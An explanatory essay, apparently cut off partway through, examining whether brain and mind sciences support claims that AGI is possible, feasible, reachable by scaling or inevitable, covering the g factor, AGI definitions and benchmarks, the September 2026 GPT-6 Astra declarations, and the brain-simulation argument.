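# Whether neuroscience, cognitive science and psychology support the belief that AGI is possible and inevitable

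## What is claimed about AGI, and what would count as evidence for it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that matches people across the whole range of mental tasks. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it works only on a fixed board under a handful of rules. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, contrast the chess program with a person, who can play the game, wonder why the opponent stormed out, and years later put the episode into a novel. There are other definitions of AGI, and Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, find no agreement among them. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter only in terms of economically valuable work.

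Many people believe that engineers can build AGI, that they will do so by extending current AI, and that nobody can prevent it. Critics, many of them cognitive scientists, reply that these beliefs come more from company promotion than from knowledge of how people think.

Some company leaders talk as if the question of whether AGI is possible were nearly settled. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here* (Horne, 2026) noted the same day that OpenAI is not officially calling the model AGI. In TechRadar's *Google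 DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*, the head of OpenAI's rival assumes that AGI will arrive and leaves open only when, speaking of a "precious window before AGI arrives".

Van Rooij and her co-authors accept computationalism, the view that thinking is a form of computation, or that scientists can usefully understand it as one. But they think the AI field as a whole has wrongly moved from this view to the belief that building a human-level system is practical, and then to presenting it as a short-term certainty. Against this, they offer what they present as a proof that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable. This means that a solution exists in principle, but no method finds it in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so every method becomes hopelessly slow on large cases. They conclude that anything engineers build in the next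 few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be like a human mind.

### Four claims that people run together

Brockman and van Rooij's group are not simply giving opposite answers to one question. At least four claims are in play:

- AGI is possible in principle: no law of nature or mathematics rules it out, whatever the cost.
- AGI is feasible: people could achieve it with time, data, energy and money that they could really have.
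- Scaling will reach AGI: larger versions or extensions of current AI methods are enough.
- AGI is inevitable: someone will build it whatever people decide.

A crewed base on Mars shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false. No law of physics forbids such a base, so it was possible in principle even in 1800, but it was not feasible then because no amount of money could have bought it. Suppose that today's economies could afford one. The hard part might still be recycling air, water and food for years without resupply, which a rocket ten times the size would not solve. The base would then be feasible, but scaling up rockets would not produce it. Or suppose that bigger rockets would be enough, because they could carry all the supplies needed. Governments could still decline to pay, so the base would not be inevitable. Something like this happened with the Moon. American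 astronauts last walked there in December 1972, and although the United States had the rockets and know-how to continue, nobody returned to the surface in the next half-century.

Anything inevitable must be feasible, and anything feasible must be possible, but the scaling claim falls outside this order. AGI could be inevitable even if scaling could not produce it, provided researchers were bound to find another method. Scaling could also work in principle and fail in practice. If a trend line reached human performance only with a model that needed more electricity than the world generates, that would support possibility and count against feasibility, at least by that route. Refuting the scaling claim therefore does not show that AGI is impossible, and proving that AGI is possible does very little to support the other three claims. Popular arguments often move from "the brain is a machine"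 to "nobody can stop it" without making these distinctions.

People who call AGI inevitable often also mean that it will come soon. Van Rooij's group argue mainly against the claim that AGI is inevitable within the foreseeable future, and less against the view that it will arrive in three hundred years.

### What there is to scale

The current methods in the scaling claim are mostly ways of building neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function that consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant, and applies a simple fixed rule to the total. With inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, the unit's output is

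f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b),

where f might be the rule "pass the total on if it is positive, otherwise pass on zero". One such unit can do almost nothing. Millions of them, with each layer feeding the next, can approximate very complicated relations between what goes in and what comes out. The weights (w) and constants (b) are the network's parameters, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more.

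Training sets the network's parameters, usually starting from random values. The training program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the error. It then adjusts all the parameters slightly in that direction and repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows, so engineers cannot read the code to find out whether a system can, for example, reason about causes. They have to test it, much as a psychologist tests a person, and this is one reason the sciences of mind are relevant to the argument.

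A large language model is a very big neural network that developers have trained on text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Given "The capital of France is", a good model assigns a high probability to "Paris". To write a paragraph, the program picks a likely word, adds it to the text and predicts again. To continue "She left the ice cube in the sun, and an hour later" sensibly, a model needs something that functions like knowledge of ice. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that predicting text well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge of the world, so mastering language makes much else possible. Developers usually train the model further afterwards, rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can check, and connect it to outside tools such as search engines and calculators.

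Scaling a system of this kind means giving it more parameters, training data and computation. OpenAI reported that its training run for Astra was its largest so far and used more than 100,000 specialised chips called GPUs.

As of December 2026, AI systems can do long stretches of professional work in ordinary software. Fried reports OpenAI's claim that Astra can lay out a printed circuit board or draft a tax return. AI also produced a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, which was among the biggest open problems in mathematics, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, in the results that accompany OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

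If Brockman is right, AGI already exists, which would settle whether it is possible and feasible. It would also largely settle the scaling claim, since Astra came out of OpenAI's biggest training run, and inevitability would become a historical question. These conclusions depend on whether Astra matches people across the whole range of mental tasks, and specialists disagree about that. Musser observes that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. Agüera y Arcas accepts the early date. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who took up the term when the idea was unfashionable, has used Astra and says that it only does things he could do himself, but faster. That is an odd objection to AGI, because the definition only requires matching a capable person. His other complaint, that the system lacks a creative spark,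 has some force, but it needs a test that other people could run.

### Where a belief came from, what justifies it, and whether it is true

The charge that belief in AGI comes from promotion is about how people came to hold the belief. Whether they have good grounds for it and whether it is true are two separate questions. Promotion here means statements about AI by parties who gain money, standing or influence if others believe them. Van Rooij and colleagues include among the meanings of "AI" a marketing sense, in which the label helps to sell technologies and gain funding, and Brockman has a stake in how the public sees his company's product.

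A patient may believe that a drug works because she saw an advertisement for it. The advertisement explains her belief but gives her rather weak grounds for it, since the maker would have advertised the drug whether or not it worked. Yet a doctor may hold the same belief with excellent grounds, having read a large, careful trial that the patient has never heard of. Whether the drug works depends on its chemistry and the patient's body, not on the advertisement. Rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from is a mistake that philosophers call the "genetic fallacy".

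The origin of a belief still has some bearing on whether it is justified. If a person expects AGI only because company leaders expect it, learning what those leaders stand to gain should lower that person's confidence. It should not lower it to zero, because the leaders also see unreleased systems and know other things that outsiders do not. Their stake in AGI is also no reason to think it impossible. It weakens one reason for believing in AGI, and the belief then depends on whatever other evidence there is.

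The same rule applies to the critics. Van Rooij and her co-authors complain that the technology companies' dominance leaves little room for their own use of AI, as a tool for building theories of the mind, so they too have something to gain from being believed. That is no argument against their proof, which has to be judged as mathematics.

Good grounds do not guarantee truth either. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune where Urbain Le Verrier had calculated that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. He later used the same kind of reasoning to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit by predicting another planet, Vulcan. The inference was reasonable because the method had worked before, but Vulcan does not exist. A forecast that a long and regular trend in AI performance will continue, or that it will stop, could be just as reasonable and still be wrong.

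### What the sciences of brain and mind could contribute

Neuroscience is the study of the nervous system, including its cells, their connections, and the signals that pass between them. Psychology is the study of behaviour and mental life, mainly through experiments and tests on people. Cognitive science combines several disciplines, including psychology and neuroscience, to try to explain how thinking works, often by treating it as information processing.

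AI is also one of the cognitive sciences, or used to be. It appears on a well-known map of the field that goes back to a 1978 report for the Sloan Foundation. Van Rooij and colleagues quote the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who gave AI two goals in the 1980s: getting computers to do smart things so that people don't have to, and simulating people on computers to find out how people work. By their account, the two communities drifted apart around the turn of the millennium. The distinction between the goals still matters because a machine built to do smart things might reach human performance without working anything like a mind, and a faithful simulation of some part of the mind might have no practical use.

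The simplest argument from neuroscience is that the human brain shows general intelligence to be physically possible. The brain is a physical object that weighs about 1.5 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts, and it produces general intelligence. Applying this argument to machines requires the further premise that the brain's abilities do not depend on something only living tissue can supply. Even with that premise, the argument supports only the claim that AGI is possible. The sun similarly shows that sustained nuclear fusion is possible, but physicists in 1950 could not have worked out from it how long a fusion power station would take to build.

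A resource estimate is more useful for judging feasibility. Researchers can count the brain's cells and connections, measure how often the cells fire, and calculate how much computing power a machine might need to do comparable work. If the estimate were a million times more than all the world's computers could supply, AGI would look infeasible. A modest estimate is weaker evidence than it seems, because engineers would also need to know what program to run.

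Neuroscience and cognitive science might also supply a mechanism that engineers could copy. An early example is the units of neural networks, which their inventors modelled loosely on nerve cells. Such findings can also count against the scaling claim if they show that the brain relies on a mechanism that current networks lack and that greater size will not create. But different algorithms and physical systems can carry out the same function, which is known as multiple realisability, so a machine may not need the brain's mechanism, just as aircraft fly without flapping their wings. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that whether human-like results require human-like processes is an empirical question, and they sketch an argument against building the answer into a definition of AGI.

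Cognitive scientists and psychologists can list the abilities that general intelligence requires and test machines for them. One such requirement comes from Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, who told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet, but should read far less than people do and learn better from it. If models still lack a listed ability as they grow, that is evidence that scaling is not enough. But these lists come from research on people and may not apply to machines.

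Language illustrates the difficulty. Some people who lose the ability to understand or speak words after brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music, which is strong evidence that language and reasoning are separable in humans. Inferring from this that a machine that learned only from language could never reason assumes that the two are also separable in machines. Agüera y Arcas argues that language models have no clean separation between their linguistic and reasoning abilities. Testing his claim requires examining the models, since evidence from patients can neither confirm nor refute it.

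Psychology also offers a measure of general ability. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists express this pattern with a statistical factor known as g. A person's score on a single exam is therefore some evidence of their general ability. It is doubtful that a machine's score is evidence of the same thing, because abilities that go together in people may not go together in a system with a different history. A machine might pass a law exam and fail at something that every person who passes it finds trivial. But without a measure that works for both people and machines, there is no good way to judge a statement like Brockman's.

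None of this bears directly on the claim that AGI is inevitable. Whether people will build AGI if they can depends on money, law, rivalry between companies and states, and what voters will tolerate, and neuroscientists have no special knowledge of these. Findings about the brain could still undermine the claim by showing that AGI is not feasible. Psychologists may have more to offer on how the belief spreads, for instance on why users so easily get the impression that a fluent chat program has a mind.

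## General intelligence in people and in machines

The g factor goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who described the pattern behind it in 1904. People with large vocabularies also tend to be good at picturing shapes from another angle, remembering strings of digits and reacting quickly. People could instead have been strong in some abilities at the expense of others, since time spent reading can't be spent on puzzles.

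A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match), with negative values when one score falls as the other rises. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. At 0.5, people who are above average on one test are typically half as far above average on the other, though many do well on one and badly on the other.

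### From correlations to g

Factor analysis condenses a table of correlations into a few underlying dimensions, or factors. Suppose a large group of people takes four tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. Rescale each test so that its variance, the usual measure of how widely scores spread, is 1. The four tests then have a total variance of 4. Now combine each person's four scores into one, giving every test a weight of ½. (The squares of the weights add up to 1, which stops an analyst from inflating the result by picking bigger weights.) The variance of the combined score has two parts:

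- the tests' own variances contribute 4 × ¼ × 1 = 1;
- the 12 pairings of one test with another contribute 12 × ¼ × 0.5 = 1.5.

The total is 2.5, the most that any weights can give. One number per person therefore accounts for 2.5/4, or 62.5%, of the variance in the four tests. If the tests were unrelated, it would account for only 25%.

For n tests that all correlate at r, the first principal component accounts for (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of the variance. With r at 0.5, this share falls to 55% for ten tests and approaches 50% as more are added. The first principal component includes some of what is peculiar to each test. With a method that removes this, the common factor would account for 50% in the four-test example. The figure for real tests of people is close to that. Their common factor, called g, usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance, according to Ilić and Gignac.

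The general factor of intelligence, g, is a robust finding. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, cites evidence that independently designed sets of tests yield g factors that correlate above 0.95, and that g predicts educational attainment, job performance and health. Researchers have reported a similar factor in mice, dogs and orangutans.

Still, g leaves about half of the variance unexplained. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory arranges abilities in three layers to account for the rest. The top layer is g, and the middle layer has about 16 broad abilities. The bottom layer has more than 80 narrow ones, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). The broad abilities include short-term memory, visual processing and processing speed. Two others, fluid reasoning and comprehension-knowledge, matter particularly for AI. Fluid reasoning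 is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and comprehension-knowledge is what a person has absorbed from their culture. Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker picks the piece that completes a visual pattern, test fluid reasoning, while vocabulary tests measure comprehension-knowledge. A system trained on most of the world's text could excel at a vocabulary test without doing well on the matrices.

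### Three ways to produce the same numbers

Spearman thought the correlations had a single cause, which he described as a kind of mental energy. Later psychologists have proposed processing speed, the efficiency of nerve cells, or a particular network in the brain. In the four-test example, suppose that half of the variance in each score comes from g and half from something specific to that test. Any two tests then correlate at 0.5.

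Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that scores on different mental tests can correlate without a single common cause. If each test draws on a random half of a large pool of small, unrelated mental processes, two tests will share about a quarter of the pool, which is half of what each one uses. Their scores will then correlate at 0.5, even though no process in the pool is general. Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory, a more recent version, also explains g by mental processes that different tests share.

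Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed a third explanation, mutualism, in 2006. In their model, abilities start out unrelated and help each other to grow. A child with a larger vocabulary follows explanations better, which improves her reasoning, and better reasoning helps her to work out what new words mean. For the level xᵢ of ability i, the equation is

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢxᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ/Kᵢ.

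The left side is how fast the ability grows, and aᵢ sets its basic rate of growth. Kᵢ is the limit the ability would reach on its own, set by genes, schooling and so on. Mᵢⱼ is how strongly another ability j helps it grow, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ. If four abilities have uncorrelated limits that vary equally from person to person, and every M is about 0.16, the adult abilities correlate at 0.5.

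All three models produce the same table of correlations, and so the same 62.5%. As Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out, factor analysis can therefore show that a common cause is possible but cannot by itself rule out other explanations. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a single capacity in the mind that would explain it. Hardly anyone disputes the pattern, but whether the capacity exists is still an open question.

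### Why g is not an amount of intelligence

Forecasts of AGI often treat intelligence as a quantity. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into it. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, objects that nobody has shown that intelligence is a quantity. He relies on the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued that an attribute is a quantity only if larger amounts of it are made up of smaller ones, as with length and mass. IQ scores lack this structure. They place a person relative to the average of a reference group, and the scale has no true zero, so someone who scores 140 does not have twice the intelligence of someone who scores 70. Brock compares IQ to the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which puts diamond one step above corundum although diamond is about four times as hard.

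Another difficulty is that factor analysis works on differences between people. If everyone in the four-test example doubled their scores, the correlations and the 62.5% would stay the same. The factor shows how people compare with one another, but it doesn't measure how far abilities could rise.

Nor do the explanations of g show that engineers could increase it without limit. If the single cause is something like the speed of nerve cells, it has physical limits, and the correlations come only from the range over which people vary. On Thomson's account there is no single cause, so engineers would have to improve thousands of separate processes. The mutualism equation does allow unlimited growth, which would happen in the four-ability example if every M were a third or more. But human abilities level off, so the links in people must be weaker than that, and data on people cannot show how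 strong the links would be in a machine.

This defeats one argument for unlimited machine intelligence, which extends a line upwards from "high-schooler" to "genius" and beyond. The conclusion could still be true, because a machine could overtake people in one ability after another until none remained. We could then fairly call it "smarter than us" even if intelligence is not a single quantity.

### A general factor across language models

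Researchers have looked for g in machines by giving language models the role of test-takers and using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, as the tests. Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 models from a public repository and removed near-copies, leaving 591. Across 12 benchmarks covering reasoning, reading, mathematics and specialised knowledge, they found positive correlations and a general factor, which by Krakauer's account explains around 66% of the variance. That is more than g explains in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks.

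Correlated scores across language models may not show a general ability, because models differ in ways that people do not. Newer cars have better brakes, engines and radios than older ones, so these features correlate across all cars ever made, but this does not mean that cars have a general ability. Newer language models are likewise bigger and trained for longer on more text. Krakauer tested part of this objection. In 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance, and 77% after he removed the effect of release date. Release date therefore does not fully explain the general factor, although the sample is small and the models come from a handful of companies that use much the same training text.

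Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested the effect of size. Across 19 sets of problems, the average correlation was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 when he removed what a model's number of parameters could predict, so size explains part of the pattern but leaves much of it unexplained. Kearns also argues that the dominant factor in earlier work is largely a stand-in for size, but his evidence for this is weaker. The dominant factor splits into two comparable ones in his preferred analysis, but it splits almost identically when he leaves size out, provided he allows for scores flattening near the top and bottom of the scale. The correlation that remains after controlling for size might also reflect the quality of training, since a small model with excellent training data can beat a large one with poor data.

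The factor may also be weakening. In Krakauer's analysis of four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from early 2023 to early 2024, but 64% among those released after September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. The later figure is based on only four models, so this is weak evidence.

A general factor in machines implies that if one language model beats another on a mathematics benchmark, it will probably beat it on a reading benchmark too. This is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't justify interpreting a machine's exam score as one would a person's. Gignac and Szodorai have proposed using "AGI" for the pattern of correlations itself, and in that sense weak language models have had AGI for years. Ilić and Gignac use the broader term "artificial general ability" and leave open whether the models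 show intelligence or only achievement, like that of a student who had already seen most of the questions.

Tests designed for people can mislead in other ways. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) describes research that ranked language models by their scores on human psychological questionnaires and then by their behaviour on matching tasks. The rankings disagreed, and for sexism and racism they ran in opposite directions. The questionnaires measured attitudes, and a reasoning test is harder to pass by giving socially acceptable answers, but the result shows that a test does not necessarily measure the same thing in machines as in people. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, says in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. She would adapt the methods psychologists use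 on babies and animals, which have the advantage of assuming very little about the subject. Psychologists learned to be careful after Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up unintended cues from its questioners.

### Definitions of AGI, from the least psychology to the most

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, without using psychology, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The advantage is that everyone can see whether machines are doing the work. But economic value can change while abilities stay the same. Brock observes that a translator does not become less intelligent when machine translation drives down her rates. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the charter's wording makes a value judgement,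 for example by favouring productivity over care or ethical judgement. The definition also fits the everyday idea of AGI badly. A system could meet it and still fail at many things that nobody pays for, while a perfect mind without a body might not meet it because it could not do physical work such as laying bricks.

In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a mathematical definition. They had collected some 70 definitions of intelligence, many of them from psychologists, and boiled them down to the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

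Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all environments μ that a computer could simulate.

- π is the agent, meaning whatever chooses the actions, such as a person or a program.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
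- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment. One that takes a 10-bit program counts for 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits for about a millionth, so simple environments count for most.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The formula does not depend on human beings, which makes it fair to machines but also hard to use. No procedure can calculate K for every environment, and the weights depend on the programming language used to write the simulations. The formula sets no human level, so it can rank agents in principle but does not define the point at which an agent becomes AGI. It does turn intelligence into a single quantity, Υ, but Υ can never exceed 1 because the weights add up to no more than 1 and so does the reward in each environment.

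François Chollet, a software engineer then at Google, drew more on psychology in 2019. He objected that a high score on a task shows only skill, which developers can increase with enough training data. Someone who has practised chess for ten thousand hours may be no more intelligent than a beginner who plays nearly as well after ten. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. Under this definition, a fair comparison of people and machines has to control for what they already know. To decide what knowledge a test should assume, Chollet turned to developmental psychology, where research on infants points to a small stock of "core knowledge" that appears early in life: that objects persist and move as wholes, that some things act towards goals, and basic notions of number and geometry.

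His ARC-AGI tests require this core knowledge and as little else as possible. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "fill in every closed shape", and applies it to a new grid. People find most of these puzzles easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of the first version, and that each task in the second was solved by at least two members of the public. Each person tried only some of the second version's tasks, and an individual attempting them all would probably have missed a few. AI systems have now caught up on both versions. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first and 95.8% on the second.

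*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the definition that relies most on psychology. It defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues took ten domains from CHC theory, weighted each at 10%, and adapted tests psychologists use on people. A score of 100% means AGI. Two OpenAI models scored as follows:

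| Domain (each worth 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

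The table is the clearest evidence that a machine can have one ability while lacking another that accompanies it in people. GPT-5, working normally, got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. An adult with those scores would be a neurological patient. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, so the totals are out of date as a description of AI. Nobody has published a comparable figure for Astra.

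*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits this definition with fixing its ten domains in advance, so that a company cannot pass by choosing tests that suit its system. It also criticizes the definition for not settling whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) questions the plain average, which lets strength in one domain hide a complete absence in another. Multiplying GPT-5's ten domain scores and taking the tenth root would give an overall score of zero, because its memory score is zero. Both methods are defensible, but they give very different impressions of how near AGI was in 2025.

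A deeper problem is that CHC theory is based on differences between people. If everybody does something equally well, that ability doesn't show up in the correlations. Intelligence tests don't measure, for example, whether people remember in the afternoon that they had a conversation in the morning. Hendrycks and colleagues filled some of these gaps by adding questions about common sense, such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. But a list of abilities based on how people differ is likely to miss some of what they share, and a system could score 100% while lacking something that no human tester had thought to check.

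Google DeepMind, the AI company that Legg went on to co-found, has moved in the same direction. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on a framework from its researchers that draws on psychology and neuroscience to name ten human faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, and proposes testing AI systems on all of them. Legg, who had co-invented a formula that left people out nearly two decades earlier, was one of the researchers.

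### The declarations of September 2026

Three days after Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived". He credited Astra, which OpenAI had trained on Nvidia's chips (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote the Hendrycks definition, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (Forrester, *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*). Altman had recently called AGI a poorly defined and "irrelevant marketing term", though he conceded that it was "sort of" here.

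A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, examined the claims in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It confirmed that neither Huang nor Brockman had named a definition, a test or a threshold, and added that no generally accepted test exists. The society therefore compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. These include Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation, and Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which it must walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed a test of ten tasks, and would take success at eight as strong evidence of AGI.

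Astra had impressive results in mathematics, software and office work, but nobody had tested it on several of the proposed abilities. For the imitation game, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. The society also warned against counting the achievements of different systems together. Within the same few days, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had formalised and checked it.

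The most quoted figure was a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a version of Chollet's test that replaces the grid puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores, 99.9% and 62.7%, from two different harnesses, the software that connects the model to the game. The standard harness, used for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses a long history when it no longer fits.

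OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games once it could keep its reasoning and a summary of its past moves. Astra's results fit this explanation. Its score varied between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, but never fell below 96% with the other harness.

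The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates its point. The second harness lets the model remember its own thoughts but does not solve the games for it. Every human player could remember their own thoughts too, so 99.9% is probably the fairer number for a comparison with people. The standard harness is better for comparing models with each other, and ARC Prize thinks that a future AGI should succeed on it too. Nobody should mix scores from the two harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8% should be compared with 62.7%, which is still an enormous jump in two months.

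Both scores compare the number of actions a player needs with a human baseline, rather than measuring the percentage of games finished, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful player on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. By Chollet's own standard of learning from little experience, Astra did better than people, at least within a game. One could object that Astra had already been trained on more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes. Whether that should count against it depends on how one counts a person's childhood and the evolution that preceded it.

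ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and does not claim that Astra has it. The games in its test have fixed rules and clear goals, which most real-world situations lack. By November, models from Google and Anthropic had also passed 97%, so the test can no longer distinguish the leading systems. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the test covers only fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation. He added that he would be very surprised if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Under a definition of AGI that requires the whole range of mental tasks, one such thing would be enough to refute Huang, while passing any number of tests would not quite prove him right.

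## The argument that a machine could in principle do what a brain does

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the popular case for AGI in a few words when the University of Toronto awarded him an honorary degree in June 2025. "The brain is a biological computer," he said, and he asked why a digital computer could not do the same things. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life* notes that he relied on intuition rather than technical detail. Written out in full, an argument of this kind has three premises and a conclusion:

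1. Human brains produce general intelligence.
2. Human brains are physical systems.
3. A computer can calculate what any physical system will do, as accurately as anyone needs.
4. So a computer could do what a human brain does, and be generally intelligent.

To get intelligent behaviour from such a simulation, engineers would connect it to cameras and microphones for input, and to a loudspeaker or robot that the calculated nerve signals could control.

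The numbered argument depends on physics, not on Sutskever's claim that the brain is a computer. Computers can simulate things that are not computers, as when astronomers use them to calculate the orbits of planets. A different version of the argument does depend on his claim. If thinking is a form of computation, as computationalism holds, engineers could run the same computation on a chip without simulating any brain tissue.

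### What neuroscience supports

Neuroscience contributes most to the premise that brains produce intelligence. Much of its evidence comes from lesions, or injuries to particular parts of the brain. In 1953 a surgeon treating Henry Molaison for epilepsy removed much of his hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, on both sides. Molaison could still hold a conversation and do well on intelligence tests, but he could no longer form lasting memories of events. Other injuries take away speech or the ability to recognise faces but leave most other abilities intact.

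Lesions alone do not quite show that the brain produces the mind, because someone who believes in an immaterial mind could say that the brain only receives it, as a radio receives music from a distant transmitter. But a broken radio garbles or silences whatever comes in, whereas brain damage can erase some memories and leave a person's speech and reading intact. Stimulation experiments strengthen the case. From the 1930s the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield applied weak electric currents to the exposed brains of awake patients. Depending on the spot, a patient's hand moved, or she could not name a familiar object, or she heard music that nobody was playing. Acting on brain tissue can therefore produce experiences as well as take abilities away.

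The premise that the brain is purely physical goes somewhat beyond this evidence. Bishop (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it*, quotes the biologist Francis Crick, who called it an "astonishing hypothesis" that a person's joys, memories and sense of self are no more than the behaviour of nerve cells and their molecules. Neuroscientists have found nothing in the brain that requires a non-physical cause, but no experiment can rule one out. Few prominent critics of AGI dispute the premise.

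### What physics supports

The Church-Turing thesis is about mechanical procedures, although people often cite it to defend the premise that computers can simulate any physical system. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proposed, in effect, that a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory) can work out anything a person could work out by following a mechanical procedure. This does not establish that a computer can simulate a planet or a brain. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system, a claim known as the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle.

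Landgrebe and Smith (2026), an AI entrepreneur and a philosopher, reject the whole argument. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, they object that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture and not a theorem. That is correct, because its truth depends on what the laws of nature are, so mathematics alone could never prove it. The evidence for it is that a computer can approximate the known laws governing atoms and molecules as closely as anyone likes, given enough time and memory.

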